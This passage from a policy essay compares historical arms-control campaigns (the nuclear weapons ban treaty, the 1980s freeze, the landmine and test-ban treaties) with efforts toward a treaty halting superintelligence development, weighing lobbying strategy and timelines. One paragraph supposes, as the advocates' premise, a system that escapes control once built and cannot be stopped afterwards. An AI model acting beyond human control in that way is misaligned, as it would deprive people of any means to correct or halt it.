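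The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. It bans them from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join and then eliminate its arsenal by a deadline, but leaves the members to choose the authority that would verify the elimination. They could postpone that choice because no nuclear-armed state had asked to join. If advocates of an AI treaty also leave its hardest parts until later, they could gather many ratifications without knowing whether the treaty would work.

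Without the nuclear powers, the members produced a legal norm and some pressure on companies, but no government has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its investments in producers of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the members condemned all nuclear threats, and later that year the G20 leaders called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Supporters see a connection, but Russia's threats over Ukraine would be enough to explain the G20's wording.

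This is the least encouraging of the three precedents for a coalition that hopes to bring in the leading powers later. Most members had no nuclear weapons to give up, just as most supporters of a superintelligence ban would have no frontier companies. Countries under American protection mostly stayed out, and several of them (Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) would be important to an AI coalition because of their role in the chip supply chain.

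AI is an easier case than nuclear weapons in one respect, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up, whereas the nuclear powers would have to surrender weapons on which they have based their defence for decades. Leaders may find it easier to forgo something than to dismantle it, which is a reason to seek agreement early. AI is harder in another respect. Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war since 1945 without a ban, partly because each can retaliate. If the advocates are right about loss of control, a single developer could cause a disaster by building the system, and no threat of retaliation would stop the system afterwards.

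### The American nuclear freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the closest historical match for a halt agreement. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like MIRI, she wanted the two rivals to stop at the same time and verify each other's compliance, and she left reductions for later.

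The campaign became far larger than anything the superintelligence campaigners have organised. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That year voters approved freeze resolutions in nine of the ten states that held a vote. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze by 278 to 149. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate never adopted the freeze. President Reagan opposed it, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states.

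The campaign informed legislators and won public support, but its proposal did not become government policy, and without that neither country froze its arsenal. The campaign may still have influenced later events. Reagan softened his language on nuclear war and in 1987 signed the treaty with Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Others point to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or argue that Reagan's military build-up had brought the Soviet Union to the table. The campaign probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, who wanted re-election, but it cannot explain why Moscow was willing to make concessions.

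For treaty advocates, this history is moderately hopeful. Failed congressional resolutions can help change what a president is willing to negotiate, and the eventual agreement may differ from the one the campaign requested. The history also shows that politicians can easily support a popular principle while funding its opposite.

The comparison has limits. American voters had known since Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does. Governments owned the missiles, so two leaders could agree to give them up without bankrupting any of the world's most valuable companies. The superpowers were also roughly equal, and a freeze would have left each able to deter the other. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would give up an American lead, which is harder to sell. A nuclear freeze would also have been more stable than a limit on training compute, because better algorithms can produce more capable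 AI from the same compute.

### The case that advocates retreated

The critics start with why the AI summits failed. In June 2025, four months after the Paris summit, G7 leaders met in Canada. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that their talks mostly left out rules for frontier AI. The leaders' statement emphasised growth, prosperity and competitiveness. If the summits failed because governments had lost interest in safety at every kind of meeting, campaigners could not solve that problem by recruiting people outside government.

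The largest gains of 2026 also came through national leaders. Burnham chose the G20, and the Trump and Xi governments agreed on a dialogue. A few more people with access to ministers or their security advisers might have influenced the content of those decisions. Instead, the campaigners concentrated on collecting signatures, which are easy to count. Signatures show funders and staff that work is progressing, so a campaign can keep collecting them after they have stopped changing policy.

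The demand for a ban may also have hurt the advocates' cause, because it allowed ministers to reject an extreme proposal and present voluntary measures as the reasonable alternative. Advocates who took part in the technical discussions might have asked for less at first but obtained a legal right of access to models. Britain still lacks that right, and any treaty would need it.

This argument is strongest for the British bill and the smaller campaigns abroad. But it assumes that governments would have listened to the same people in private. AI companies already had far more meetings with ministers, and people who wanted to slow them down had little to offer in return for access.

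### The case that advocates prepared

The other side points out that summit delegates met for a few days on an agenda set by the host, and that none of the four hosts asked them to negotiate a binding agreement. Drafters, by contrast, spent months on chip registers and inspections and learned which parts of a treaty were still missing. Their findings remain useful even if governments never adopt MIRI's text.

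Advocates would need legislators' votes, both for the domestic laws behind a halt and for American approval of a treaty. A crisis would be a bad time to explain the subject to them for the first time. Legislators also provide some continuity when governments change. Britain changed prime minister in July 2026, but most of the MPs who had attended briefings under the previous government were still in Parliament and could write to the new one.

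Government leaders did become interested again. According to the Global Call's organisers, France named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency in February 2026, and Britain's G20 plan followed in the autumn. Campaigners now have draft articles, definitions and a group of informed politicians to offer those meetings, which is much more than they would have had if they had only waited for a better summit.

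The work also took little staff time by the standards of lobbying. About three people worked on it for 16 months, or four person-years in total. If it made even a small difference to the G20 agenda, few other activities could have done as much with the same amount of work. Advocates did not have to give up the summits to do it, and they kept sending requests to the hosts.

The weak point of this defence is that preparation has value only if somebody uses it, and a government that rejects the aim can ignore an excellent draft indefinitely. The defence therefore justifies work that would help the United States and China, such as research on verification, much better than it justifies collecting another hundred signatures in a parliament whose government already knows the campaign's views. The illustrative calculation likewise suggests that more briefings add little once legislators are reasonably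 well informed, while a draft that both superpowers could accept quickly might add a lot.

### Would a treaty come too late?

Advocates may run out of time even if they choose the right governments. The three precedents took years to get from the start of the campaign to an agreement in force.

| Campaign | Start | Agreement signed or adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992 | 1997 | 1999 | Over 6 years |
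| Nuclear weapons ban | 2007 | 2017 | 2021 | Nearly 14 years |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | 1987 (a different treaty) | 1988 | About 8 years |

ControlAI started in October 2023, the year in which campaigners circulated the first draft treaties. Counting from then, an agreement that took as long as these precedents would take effect between about 2030 and 2037. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think such systems might then produce superintelligence within months or a few years. If those forecasts are right, a treaty that took the usual time could easily take effect after superintelligence had been built.

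Advocates reply that most of this time passes before governments decide to act. Canada's invitation of October 1996 led to a signed landmine treaty in 14 months. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was faster still. American and British diplomats presented a draft in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The next July, negotiators in Moscow settled the final text in under two weeks, and the treaty took effect in October. They could move quickly because their governments had argued over the details for years. This is probably the best precedent for the theory that a prepared text and a scare can together produce a treaty.

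The test ban also shows the risk of haste. The governments could not agree on inspections for underground explosions, so they left underground tests out of the ban, and those tests continued for decades. Negotiators rushing a superintelligence treaty would probably regulate large training runs, which they can detect, but leave out research because it is mostly undetectable. Better algorithms from that research would then weaken the agreement from its first year.

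The staged path that Scher and colleagues propose could save some of this time. They also point out that once someone has built a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. That is a good reason to start early, but a treaty still might not be ready in time. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, Trump would still be president, and American consent would depend on whether he changed his mind.
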